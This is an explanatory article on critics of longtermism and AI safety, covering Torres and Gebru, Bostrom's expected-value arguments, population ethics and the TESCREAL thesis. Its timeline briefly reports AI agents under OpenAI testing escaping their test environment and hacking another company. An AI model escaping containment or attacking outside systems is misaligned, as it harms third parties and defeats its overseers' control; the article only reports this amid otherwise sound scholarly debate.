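# Public criticism of longtermism and AI safety research, and its effect on the field's reputation

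## Longtermism, AI safety and the people who criticise them

Since 2021 some writers and scholars have publicly attacked longtermism and AI safety. Longtermism is a moral view about the far future, and AI safety is a research field, developed partly under its influence, that tries to prevent catastrophes from advanced artificial intelligence. The best-known critics, the philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, argue that longtermism and AI safety are morally dangerous, are rooted in eugenics, and draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Since 2023 investors, and later officials in the second Trump administration, have attacked many of the same longtermists and AI safety researchers for nearly the opposite reason, accusing them of obstructing AI. Understanding the dispute requires about six terms, which the participants often conflate.

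### The ideas and the movements

Longtermism is the view that making the far future go better should be one of our main moral priorities today. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord coined the word around 2017. They argue that future people count as much as people alive now, that there may be vastly more of them, and that our choices can make their lives better or worse, or prevent them from existing. Strong longtermism goes further, holding that effects on the far future matter more than any other feature of our most important choices. Someone who accepts only the weaker view can still give most of their money to malaria nets, which a strong longtermist would find hard to justify.

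An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, even if it didn't kill everyone. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be among the worst events in history, but it would not qualify if civilisation recovered. Longtermists care about existential risks because extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, and because extinction is permanent, which makes it one of the few far-future effects anyone can predict with confidence.

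Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer recalls talking, less than 20 years ago, with the small group of Oxford students who started it, influenced by his 1972 essay on famine. Their first organisation, Giving What We Can, asked members to pledge at least a tenth of their income. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, says donors have sent more than $2.6 billion to the ones it recommends, and estimates that this money will save over 340,000 lives. Other members of the movement took up animal suffering, and others worked on nuclear war, bioterrorism and AI. Singer writes that some of this last group held that losing all future generations would far outweigh any short-term concern. EA and longtermism overlap here, but an effective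 altruist who pays for bed nets need not be a longtermist.

The rationalist community is the network around the website LessWrong. Its members try to reason well, mainly about probability and their own biases, and they worried about advanced AI before most computer scientists did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the site. He had earlier co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to work on the dangers of advanced AI.

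### How AI safety grew out of them

AI safety here means research and policy work aimed mainly at preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI. The worry is older than any of these movements (Singer notes that Alan Turing voiced it in the 1950s). The movements added people willing to work on it full time and donors willing to pay them.

The same people and organisations come up repeatedly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose writing on existential risk inspired MacAskill and Ord, ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The institute shared office space with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a connection Torres raised at *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a live Truthdig event with Gebru. 80,000 Hours, a careers service from the same Oxford circle, is one of the organisations that work on longtermist causes.

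The money came largely from the technology industry. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, names two of the movement's chief patrons: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype. Moskovitz gave through Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which reportedly donated $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Yáñez-Richards adds that EA donors also financed the beginnings of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. A third patron, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave through a foundation that shut down when his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

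People disagree about how far this makes Anthropic an EA company. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that its president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading proponent of EA who now works at the company. Scribner notes, however, that neither Amodei nor her brother Dario, the chief executive, has identified as an effective altruist. Torres nevertheless calls the company "basically an EA organization," which fits its early staff and funders better than it fits what its leaders say about themselves.

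Many AI safety researchers are neither longtermists nor effective altruists. People can object to a machine that might kill those alive today without holding any theory about future generations, and much of the daily work, such as testing whether a model deceives its users or will help with a cyberattack, makes sense even if the stakes are far smaller. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern neural networks, came to the subject from mainstream computer science. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", since global health has for years received much more of the movement's money. He had good reason to want some distance between the two in the autumn of 2026, but outsiders can check his claim about funding.

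AI ethics is research and advocacy aimed mainly at harms AI causes now, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. Someone in AI ethics might ask whether a hiring program marks down women, while someone in AI safety might ask whether people could still switch off a program much more capable than they are. Some authors use "AI safety" for both, so two people who say they favour it can mean different things.

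### Gebru and Torres

Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa in an Eritrean family, fled Ethiopia at 15 during its war with Eritrea, and eventually received political asylum in the United States. She took a doctorate in computer vision at Stanford. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph of their face. They broke the results down by sex and skin tone together, which revealed a difference that a single accuracy figure would have hidden. The programs misclassified darker-skinned women up to about 35 per cent of the time, and lighter-skinned men less than 1 per cent.

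That year she joined Google, where she led a team on the ethics of AI with the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published in 2021, with the linguist Emily M. Bender and four others. The "parrot" is a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text which words tend to follow which. The paper claims that such a program strings words together without understanding them and can repeat the prejudices in that text in fluent prose. It also covers the energy and money the largest models consume, and their use for disinformation.

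Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it. She replied that she would remove her own name if the company told her who had reviewed the work and set up a more open process for later papers. Otherwise, she would discuss a date for leaving. Google ended her employment at once, in December 2020, saying that it had accepted her resignation. Time reports both this account and Gebru's, which is that Google fired her. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, agrees with Gebru. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, defended the decision, saying that the paper ignored recent work on reducing bias and energy use. About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 academics and other supporters signed a letter of protest.

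The dispute was with her employer over who may publish criticism of its products, not over longtermism, and it came before her public fight with effective altruists. A year later, in December 2021, she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's effects on marginalised groups and works outside the big companies.

Torres, who uses the pronoun "they", once belonged to the field they now attack. They grew up in a fundamentalist evangelical family in Maryland and trace their interest in the end of the world to the frequent talk of the Rapture there. For about a decade they called themselves a longtermist, an effective altruist and a transhumanist (someone who wants to use technology to take human beings beyond their present physical and mental limits). They wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, and in 2017 published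 an introduction to existential risks that received a good review in the journal *Futures*.

In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) describes turning against effective altruism (EA). When a colleague at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk remarked in 2019 that "Effective Altruism is the devil", Torres strongly disagreed, but a few months later was "basically on board". Torres began opposing EA publicly in 2021 and now calls it a dangerous cult. As a former member, Torres knows the literature and the people, which gives the criticism some weight. Torres also has a grievance, since they say the Future of Life Institute pushed them out and took down their writing once they turned against its outlook.

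A philosophical disagreement about human extinction also underlies the dispute. Torres does not want humanity to die out, but thinks extinction would not be bad in itself if it happened without violence, for instance through falling birth rates. Most longtermists think the largest part of the loss would be the generations who never get to live.

### Three families of critics

Critics of longtermism and AI safety research fall into at least three camps, and some of them would be appalled if the others got what they want.

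AI ethics scholars and writers on the left, among them Gebru, Torres and Bender, want the companies that build AI to answer to the public for what their products do now. Gebru distrusts talk of machines that think for themselves because it "ascribes agency to a tool rather than the humans building the tool" (Fortune, 2023), which excuses those humans from responsibility. She has since told CNN, according to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, that citizens should help to decide which technologies get built and who is responsible for them. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) makes a class-based criticism in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, arguing that Silicon Valley's elite took up EA because it justified the oligarchy they already wanted.

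Some philosophers and insiders accept part of the project and want to reform it. David Thorstad, a philosopher who used to work at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a centre of longtermist research, argues that longtermists greatly overestimate the value of reducing existential risk. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, object that a small and unrepresentative group has let its own values shape the study of risks to everyone. These critics get less press than Torres or Gebru but are harder to dismiss, because they agree that catastrophes deserve study.

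Investors, executives and officials who attack AI safety want AI built faster, and they want America to build it before China does. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen set the tone in 2023 with a manifesto that listed "existential risk" among ideas hostile to progress. It also listed "tech ethics", so Gebru's side is unlikely to see him as an ally. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" pushing for regulation. "Doomer" is a mostly derogatory word for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction. Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'* reports that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, believes effective altruists are trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans.

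Critics with different aims use some of the same vocabulary. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report on a September 2026 memo they obtained, in which a Trump political adviser portrayed EA as a fringe and cultish collective. Torres also uses the word "cult", but fears that Anthropic's stock market flotation will bring billions into the movement, while the adviser objects that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline". The criticism also crosses party lines. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists believe is "crazy".

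### From 2021 to autumn 2026

- July and October 2021: Torres attacks longtermism in essays for *Current Affairs* and *Aeon*.
- December 2021: Gebru launches DAIR; Cremer and Kemp publish their critique from within.
- August 2022: MacAskill takes longtermism to a general readership with *What We Owe the Future*.
- November 2022: FTX collapses.
- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
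- October 2023: Andreessen publishes his manifesto.
- April 2024: Gebru and Torres publish their paper on "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven movements that they treat as one bundle.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses that AI agents it was testing escaped their test environment and hacked another company.
- Early September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone; days later Dario Amodei calls for slower development.
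- Mid-September 2026: Trump calls the danger "a hoax", and the Defense Department posts the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".
- 30 September 2026: Gebru wins a Right Livelihood Award "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence", in the words of Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026).
- November 2026: Robinson tells AFP that EA, after several difficult years, is "on an up right now".

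## The moral case against longtermism

Torres made the case against longtermism in three works published in 2021. The first was a short book, which they announced on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?* (2021). Torres claimed there that longtermism "has all the ideological ingredients needed to justify a genocidal catastrophe". Two essays followed, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021) in Current Affairs in July and *Against longtermism* in Aeon in October. In the Aeon essay, Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

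The moral case against longtermism takes most of its premises from longtermists. They argue that the future may hold astronomically many people and that every good life adds to the value of the world, so a tiny cut in the risk of extinction can be worth more than relieving enormous suffering now. Torres concludes that this belief gives people an excuse to neglect those alive today, or even to kill them.

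### From large numbers to small probabilities

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom made the best-known calculation of how many people could live in the future. He assumed that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. If each life lasts about a century, there is room for ten million successive populations of a billion people, or 10¹⁶ lives.

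He then asked what it would be worth to lower the risk of losing all of them by a millionth of one percentage point. The usual method is to calculate an expected value, multiplying what is at stake by the change in its probability. A percentage point is 10⁻², and a millionth of that is 10⁻⁸, so:

10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

That is a hundred million lives. By this reasoning, someone choosing between saving a million people for certain and reducing the risk of extinction by a barely detectable amount should reduce the risk.

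Bostrom's sum depends on moral assumptions as well as a large population. He assumes that a typical life has positive value, that two such lives have twice the value of one, and that it makes no difference when people live or whether they already exist. These are roughly the assumptions of total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing. He doesn't defend them, but presents them as a simplified version of one important class of moral theories and says they could be relaxed.

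If future minds run on computers, the estimates are much larger. Bostrom puts the lower bound at 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. (Torres mistakenly gives this as 10⁵⁴ people, which doesn't affect the argument.) Even if this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, Bostrom writes, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. His own figures give 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times more, but the difference hardly matters. As Torres noted in Salon (2022), Bostrom had written in 2003 that what counts "is not the exact numbers but the fact that they are huge".

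Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, and MacAskill made a similar calculation in 2021 with only 10¹⁴ future lives, and found that reducing the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁸ equals saving a million lives. Torres turns this into a choice between two buttons, one that saves a million living people and one that very slightly raises the chance that 10¹⁴ people will one day exist. Torres writes that Greaves and MacAskill would have to choose by flipping a coin, but that most readers would not.

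Torres agrees with longtermists that a person living in a billion years matters as much as one living today, but rejects the assumption that bringing someone into existence is as good as saving someone who already exists. Other philosophers accept that assumption but doubt the probabilities in longtermist calculations. Many longtermists accept the whole calculation but deny that it justifies atrocities. Each of these disagreements challenges a different part of longtermism.

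### The passages Torres relies on

Torres's case also depends on quotations, mostly from Bostrom, and some of them read differently in context.

The phrase "mere ripples" comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that people are badly prepared for extinction because they learned to handle danger by trial and error, from disasters that left survivors. His examples include Chernobyl, AIDS and the two world wars. He wrote that these were tragic for the people they struck, but that from the point of view of humankind as a whole "even the worst of these catastrophes are mere ripples". A page earlier, he said that calling a disaster "endurable" does not make it acceptable, and that a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade would be extremely horrible.

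The context shows that Bostrom was not dismissing the Second World War, but it is only a partial defence. In the next sentence he writes that such events "haven't significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness". That is a judgement about how much the deaths count towards that total, not about how people learn to manage risk, so readers who find the whole exercise repugnant have not misunderstood him.

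Other cuts Torres makes to quotations are harder to defend. Torres quotes Bostrom calling the collapse of civilisation "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but leaves out his next sentence, which suggests that perhaps we should regard both collapse and extinction as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Torres also quotes him as saying that priorities one to four should be to reduce existential risk. Bostrom's sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", so he was describing what follows from a theory that he does not hold himself.

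Bostrom wrote in 2013 that altruism is too scarce to "fritter it away on a plethora of feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Singer, who supports effective altruism, called this "harsh language" to use about helping the global poor. In the same passage, Bostrom says that avoiding existential catastrophe is at best a rule of thumb, since "there clearly are moral ends other than" preventing one. But he still ranks the alternatives far below it, so the context barely changes the meaning of his remark about charity.

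The most damaging quotation comes from the 2013 doctoral thesis of Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later oversaw grants to the Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that saving a life in a rich country may have larger ripple effects than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. He concluded that saving the life in the rich country therefore seemed to him substantially more important, "other things being equal". Torres says this supports white supremacy as the legal scholar Frances Lee Ansley uses the term, which includes systems that keep white people in a privileged position whether or not anyone in them hates other races.

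Beckstead's defenders point out that he considered all these lives equally valuable in themselves and compared only their side effects. Other things are also far from equal, since saving a life costs much less in a poor country. While writing the thesis, he served on the board of Giving What We Can, which then worked only on global poverty, and gave away thousands of dollars from a student income of about $20,000. The charge that he is personally racist is therefore very weak.

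Beckstead's argument is troubling even when two patients would cost the same to treat. Suppose a hospital ship can take one more patient, and the candidates are an engineer from Denmark and a farmer from Malawi with the same illness. The argument favours the engineer. Most people think the wealth of a patient's country should not count, and a longtermist who agrees needs some principle besides the sum of consequences to explain why.

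### Whether possible people count

The assumption behind Torres's buttons belongs to population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Many people feel that creating a happy person is morally neutral. On this view, parents who decide against a third child have not wronged that child or made the world worse. If that is right, Bostrom's sum should exclude the 10¹⁶ lives and include only the people a catastrophe would kill.

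Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this point in a 2022 review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. He argued that much of the longtermist case depends on MacAskill being right to reject neutrality. Setiya does not share Torres's quarrel with effective altruists, and his objection does not depend on anyone being callous or dishonest.

Longtermists have two good arguments against neutrality. First, nearly everyone thinks it would be wrong to create a child who would know nothing but agony, so at least some possible people count, and it is odd if their suffering can count against creating them but their happiness can never count in favour. Second, suppose a couple could have a child with a good life or a different child with a wonderful one. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, then the two children's lives must be equally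 good outcomes, which is false. Defenders of neutrality have to say that "neutral" means something looser than "equal", and explain what it does mean.

Some longtermists appeal instead to intuition, using a thought experiment in which everyone alive discovers they are sterile. They argue that people would be sad partly because some of them had wanted children, and partly because nobody would be around later to hear music or laugh at a joke. The example will not persuade Torres, who does not think a peaceful end to humanity would be bad in itself.

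If neutrality is true, it undermines strong longtermism most, because that view depends on the enormous number of possible future people. It does less damage to the weaker view. Someone can be neutral about how many people live in the year 3000 and still want whoever does live then to be free and to have a tolerable climate. A permanent dictatorship would be terrible on almost any theory, since it would ruin lives that people were going to live anyway.

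### Whether the numbers are right

Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wrote the most useful early reply. In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, Belfield (2021) conceded that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but argued that they do not apply to later writers, above all Ord in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord connects concern for the future with obligations to the past, virtue and conservatism, so readers need not be total utilitarians to share it. The argument also does not depend on simulated people, because trillions of ordinary people could live even if humanity never left Earth and lasted only as long as a typical mammal species.

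Belfield says that Bostrom's appeal to tiny probabilities was a very counterintuitive way to put his case. Philosophers had already spent a decade worrying about such probabilities under the name of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an absurdly large reward in exchange for your wallet. However little you trust him, he can always promise enough to make the expected value of handing it over positive. If a theory implies that you should give him the wallet, there is probably a mistake in the theory.

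Belfield thinks longtermists can avoid the problem because the real probabilities are much higher. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and Belfield believes that good policies, such as strong arms control, could reduce it by 1 to 10 per cent. If such a catastrophe would kill everyone, a 1 per cent cut in that one-in-six risk would save, in expectation, about 13 million of the eight billion people now alive, without counting future people.

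This reply is strong if the estimates are roughly right, but nobody can check them against a record of past extinctions. Bostrom himself says that such figures "rely heavily on subjective judgment". The reply also works better for governments than for individual donors, whose own effect on the risk may be tiny. Greaves and MacAskill used a tiny probability in 2021 to get their million lives, although Belfield suggests that only Bostrom's early work relies on such probabilities. They went further with AI, estimating that every $100 spent on making a superintelligent machine safe is worth a trillion lives, if 10²⁴ people might otherwise come to exist. Torres can therefore fairly cite that estimate against longtermists other than Bostrom.

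In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad argues that longtermists overestimate the value of reducing existential risk, though he does not dispute that future people count. He looks for mistakes in the calculation behind Bostrom's example of 10¹⁶ future lives. One mistake concerns cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at any time in the billion years the example covers. Thorstad argues that people today can mostly affect only the risk in the next century or so, and that humanity would still have to survive all the centuries after that.

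For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, the risk in each century would have to stay below about two in a million. If the risk were 1 per cent in every century, humanity could expect to last roughly another hundred centuries, which at a billion people per century gives 10¹¹ future lives. Cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would then be worth a thousand lives, compared with a hundred million in Bostrom's calculation. If every century carried Ord's one-in-six risk, the same cut would be worth about fifty lives.

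A high estimate of the danger therefore reduces the expected size of the future, and so the expected value of surviving this century. Longtermists usually answer that the present is exceptionally dangerous and that the risk will fall to almost nothing if humanity gets through it. One reason they give for expecting this fall is superintelligent AI. Torres's Current Affairs essay reports Tallinn's view that all the other risks become much more manageable once people get AI right. Tallinn may be right, but this answer makes the case for strong longtermism depend on a forecast that humanity will stay safe for millions of years, which is much harder to defend than the claim that future people matter.

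It is also hard to know which actions help. Bostrom admits that saving a billion lives would raise or lower the total existential risk by an amount that almost certainly matters more than the lives themselves. If so, someone who judges everything by its effect on the far future cannot say whether saving a billion people is good or bad without knowing which way the risk would change, which nobody knows. Work aimed directly at preventing extinction has this problem too, though to a lesser degree. For example, research on dangerous viruses could start a pandemic as well as prevent one.

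### Neglect and atrocity

Torres says that adding up the value of future lives could excuse both neglect and atrocity. The charge of neglect is more plausible, because neglect could result from people simply doing what longtermists recommend.

Climate change is Torres's main example. Ord gives it a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, against 1 in 10 for AI, and Tallinn told an interviewer in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk without runaway warming. Torres objects that people who accept these estimates have a reason to treat drowned islands and lethal heat in South Asia as minor, because most of the harm will come in the next few centuries, but does not show that the estimates are too low. Greaves and MacAskill wrote that when evaluating actions, one can often ignore effects in the first hundred or even thousand years, and that short-run effects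 "act as little more than tie-breakers".

Several philosophers share the worry that longtermism leads people to neglect present problems. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) argues that the huge number of imagined future people makes the moral problems of the present seem insignificant. Rupert Read, writing in The Conversation, wants societies to think about what Earth will be like in a thousand years, when most of its ice may have melted, but he agrees with Torres that a group indifferent to climate breakdown has taken over the word "long-termist". Singer wrote in 2021 that viewing everything in terms of extinction may lead people to treat today's problems as negligible and nearly any means of survival as justified. His warning carries particular weight because he accepts much of the utilitarian reasoning and thinks extinction is well worth preventing.

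Longtermists answer that they do care about the climate and have helped send millions of dollars to climate charities. They put more into AI and engineered pandemics partly because far fewer people work on those, so an extra researcher makes more difference. That is a fair reason for choosing a career, but it is an incomplete account of what matters, because strong longtermists would give the present little weight even if every cause had the same number of people working on it.

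The atrocity argument applies this calculation to an extreme case. In the mini-book, Torres considers a chance of less than one in a million that someone in Germany is building a weapon that could end humanity, and asks whether a longtermist would destroy the whole country with nuclear weapons to prevent it. A one-in-a-million risk to 10¹⁶ lives, Bostrom's most cautious figure, amounts to an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. The Swedish scholar Olle Häggström, who is worried about existential risk, had expressed alarm at what a political leader might do if persuaded by such a calculation.

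Belfield calls this a classic objection to all consequentialism, which judges actions only by their results. Longtermists can add moral limits, as most people do, and hold that no benefit to future generations permits mass murder. They can also argue that a state that bombed its neighbours on a one-in-a-million suspicion would make extinction more likely. Belfield finds the accusation odd, given how much longtermists value peace and disarmament. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* similarly objects that Torres finds the danger mainly in "wild thought experiments" and what they might imply.

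These replies are good but incomplete. Many philosophers who believe in rights think that rights can be overridden when the stakes are high enough, and that it would be permissible to kill one innocent person to save a million. Longtermists think the stakes are much higher than most people do. A longtermist who believes in rights therefore has to say either that some rights can never be overridden, or how many lives must be at stake to override them. Bostrom has also argued, in work Torres cites, that pre-emptive violence and worldwide surveillance should remain options for averting catastrophe. Belfield rejects the surveillance, arguing that the main dangers come from states and large companies, which cameras pointed at private citizens would do little to stop.

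How likely any of this is remains guesswork. A reader of the mini-book reasonably asked Torres to estimate the probability that, within a century, somebody would kill a million or more people in a genocide justified by longtermist ideas. Almost any cause with unlimited stakes could be used to justify a massacre, and religious and nationalist causes have been, but none of the 2021 works contains a case of a longtermist killing for the far future.

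### Which longtermism is the real one

Torres has answered the complaint that they attack only an extreme version of longtermism. They told readers of the mini-book that its target was "Bostromism", a combination of total utilitarianism and transhumanism that had hugely influenced the leading longtermists. *A Harmful Idea*, which appears to be Torres's own reply to another critic, calls the mild definition misleading. It argues that most people who hear "future people have moral worth" take it to mean that anyone who does exist later will matter as much as people now, while on the stronger versions, improving the world means creating as many of these future people as possible.

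One participant in the forum discussion of the mini-book, who was not defending its conclusions, made the same point more generally. If most members of a movement hold a strange belief, people may criticise the movement for it, even when the movement's official definition leaves it out. Otherwise any group could avoid criticism by including only uncontroversial beliefs in its definition.

Belfield's distinction does not settle the matter, because Torres did not invent the view they criticize. Greaves and MacAskill defended strong longtermism in print, and Beckstead wrote that shaping the coming "millions, billions, and trillions of years" is of overwhelming importance. But Ord's proposal for a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity makes itself safe and then takes its time deciding what to do, is a real departure from Bostrom, who counts the permanent failure to reach advanced technology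 as an existential catastrophe. Belfield argues that under Ord's scheme, people could decide never to leave Earth or alter their bodies without having wasted humanity's potential. Torres tends to treat such changes as presentation. Showing a shared intellectual ancestry is not enough to support that reading, and Torres would need evidence that Ord's followers privately want the larger population anyway.

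The objections about neutrality and cumulative risk therefore seriously weaken strong longtermism, but the atrocity argument does so only for strong longtermists who accept no firm moral limits. The modest claim that the long-term future is a key priority withstands most of these objections. Torres nearly accepts it in the Current Affairs essay, where they urge readers to "care about the long term" without being longtermists.

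The moral argument against longtermism weakens the case for AI safety only if the probability of catastrophe is very low. If Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI were right and the catastrophe killed everyone, the expected number of deaths among people now alive would be 800 million, and Torres's objections to counting possible people would not change that figure. If the true chance were one in a billion, the expected number would be eight, and anyone who still ranked AI above malaria would have to count the 10¹⁶ future lives to justify it.

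## The TESCREAL thesis and the charge of eugenics

Torres's 2021 essays were about what longtermists believe. Torres and Gebru then examined where those beliefs came from, in a critique that also covers many people who have never called themselves longtermists. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in April 2024, they argue that seven overlapping ideologies motivate the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. They trace these ideologies to eugenics, the project of improving the human race by influencing who has children.

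The acronym began as a convenience. At the Truthdig event with Gebru, Torres explained that describing Bostrom alone meant listing several movements he belonged to, and that doing the same for everyone else in the paper was "just unmanageable". The acronym spread well before the paper came out. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres (2023) listed the Financial Times, Business Insider and VentureBeat among the outlets that had used it, and noted that Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter.

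The letters stand for seven movements, roughly in the order in which they appeared:

- Transhumanism: people should use technology to overcome the limits of their bodies and minds.
- Extropianism: intelligence, order and lifespans should grow without limit, with free markets rather than governments in charge.
- Singularitarianism: AI that improves itself will soon outrun human understanding and transform the world.
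- Cosmism: people merged with machines should spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalism: people can train themselves to reason better, as members of the LessWrong community try to do.
- Effective altruism: people should use evidence and calculation to do the most good.
- Longtermism: positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority.

Gebru and Torres make several claims about this bundle, and a reader can accept some and reject others. They say that the seven movements share people, institutions and a hope of transforming humanity, and that they descend from eugenics and still carry the eugenicists' prejudices. They also say that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI and, separately, that nobody can properly test a system like AGI for safety. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes their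 evidence as a mixture of writings by the movements' leaders, investigative reporting on who funded whom, and scholarship on the history of eugenics and transhumanism.

### Shared people and shared hopes

Some of the same people were involved in several of these movements. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later helped create longtermism. Yudkowsky took part in the Extropian movement, and the investor Peter Thiel gave Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute more than $1.6 million. These ties were public, and the people concerned have mostly described them themselves.

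Other connections are weaker. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a sympathetic guide to the paper, has a chart of "where the money went" that shows $5.16 million passing from Open Philanthropy to Elon Musk's company xAI. According to the small print, the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI. The list of people is also broad. According to Jaiswal, it includes billionaires who subscribe to the ideologies "and/or their techno-utopian vision of the future", so being very optimistic about technology is enough to qualify. This is why the list includes both Andreessen and Moskovitz, although Andreessen attacks the safety work that Moskovitz funds.

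Ozy Brennan, a critic of the TESCREAL thesis, makes the best case for grouping these ideologies together. Writing in Asterisk, Brennan compares the bundle to liberal democracy. Republicans and Democrats disagree about nearly everything, but a medieval peasant would notice that both want citizens to vote and to be free to criticise their rulers. Similarly, Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop and Andreessen thinks that stopping it would kill people, but both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. The acronym helps outsiders who don't know about these assumptions and would otherwise find the argument between the two men baffling.

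Brennan objects that Torres moves from the assumptions behind a debate to the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle another galaxy. Gebru and Torres acknowledge this in the paper, writing that the ideologies drive the race "even though not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes" to them. But Torres has since made the claim stronger. In a reference entry titled *TESCREAL*, Torres calls the bundle a "movement" dating from the early 1990s, and says the movement holds that humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible while making sure its builders can control it. Yet Yudkowsky, one of the movement's central figures, wants a treaty against building AGI, backed if necessary by military strikes.

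R.U. Sirius, a writer who has spent decades around transhumanists, raised a similar doubt in introducing his Mindplex interview with Torres. He asked whether many people really accept the whole package, and said his reaction to those who take themselves too seriously had always been "are you for real?"

James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh went further in a 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They argued that Gebru and Torres had built a conspiracy theory by linking incompatible groups to one another, and then all of them to racism and right-wing politics. "Conspiracy theory" is too strong, because nothing in Gebru and Torres's paper requires a secret plan. Hughes and Sennesh are right, though, that two people can sit on the same board and want different things, and that transhumanism has long included socialists and social democrats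 as well as libertarians. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes "distinct but overlapping communities", which fits the evidence better than either a single movement or a conspiracy.

### The line back to eugenics

Francis Galton, an English scientist and cousin of Darwin, argued in 1869 that people inherit their abilities and that careful marriages could produce a "highly-gifted race of men". He coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. His followers wanted people they considered fit to have more children (positive eugenics) and people they considered unfit to have fewer or none (negative eugenics). California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and the Nazis used its programme as a model.

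Gebru and Torres call this the first wave. They date a second wave to the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter a child's traits within one generation, without selective breeding. They treat the TESCREAL movements as the prime example of the second wave.

Julian Huxley, an English biologist, is the main link between transhumanism and eugenics. In 1957 he used the word "transhumanism" for the belief that humanity could transcend itself, partly by controlling heredity, and two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Transhumanists don't hide this ancestry, and Bostrom discusses Huxley in his history of the movement. So the claim that these movements descend from eugenics holds for transhumanism, and reasonably well for the Extropians and others who grew directly out of it.

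The link to eugenics is much weaker for effective altruism, whose founders set out to give money to the poorest people in the world, an aim nearly opposite to Galton's. The connection runs through Bostrom's later influence on MacAskill and Ord, which matters for their longtermism but has little bearing on someone who pays for malaria nets. Torres now also traces the movement to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism, whose followers hoped to conquer death and settle space. Cosmism arguably explains the longtermists' interest in other galaxies better than Galton does.

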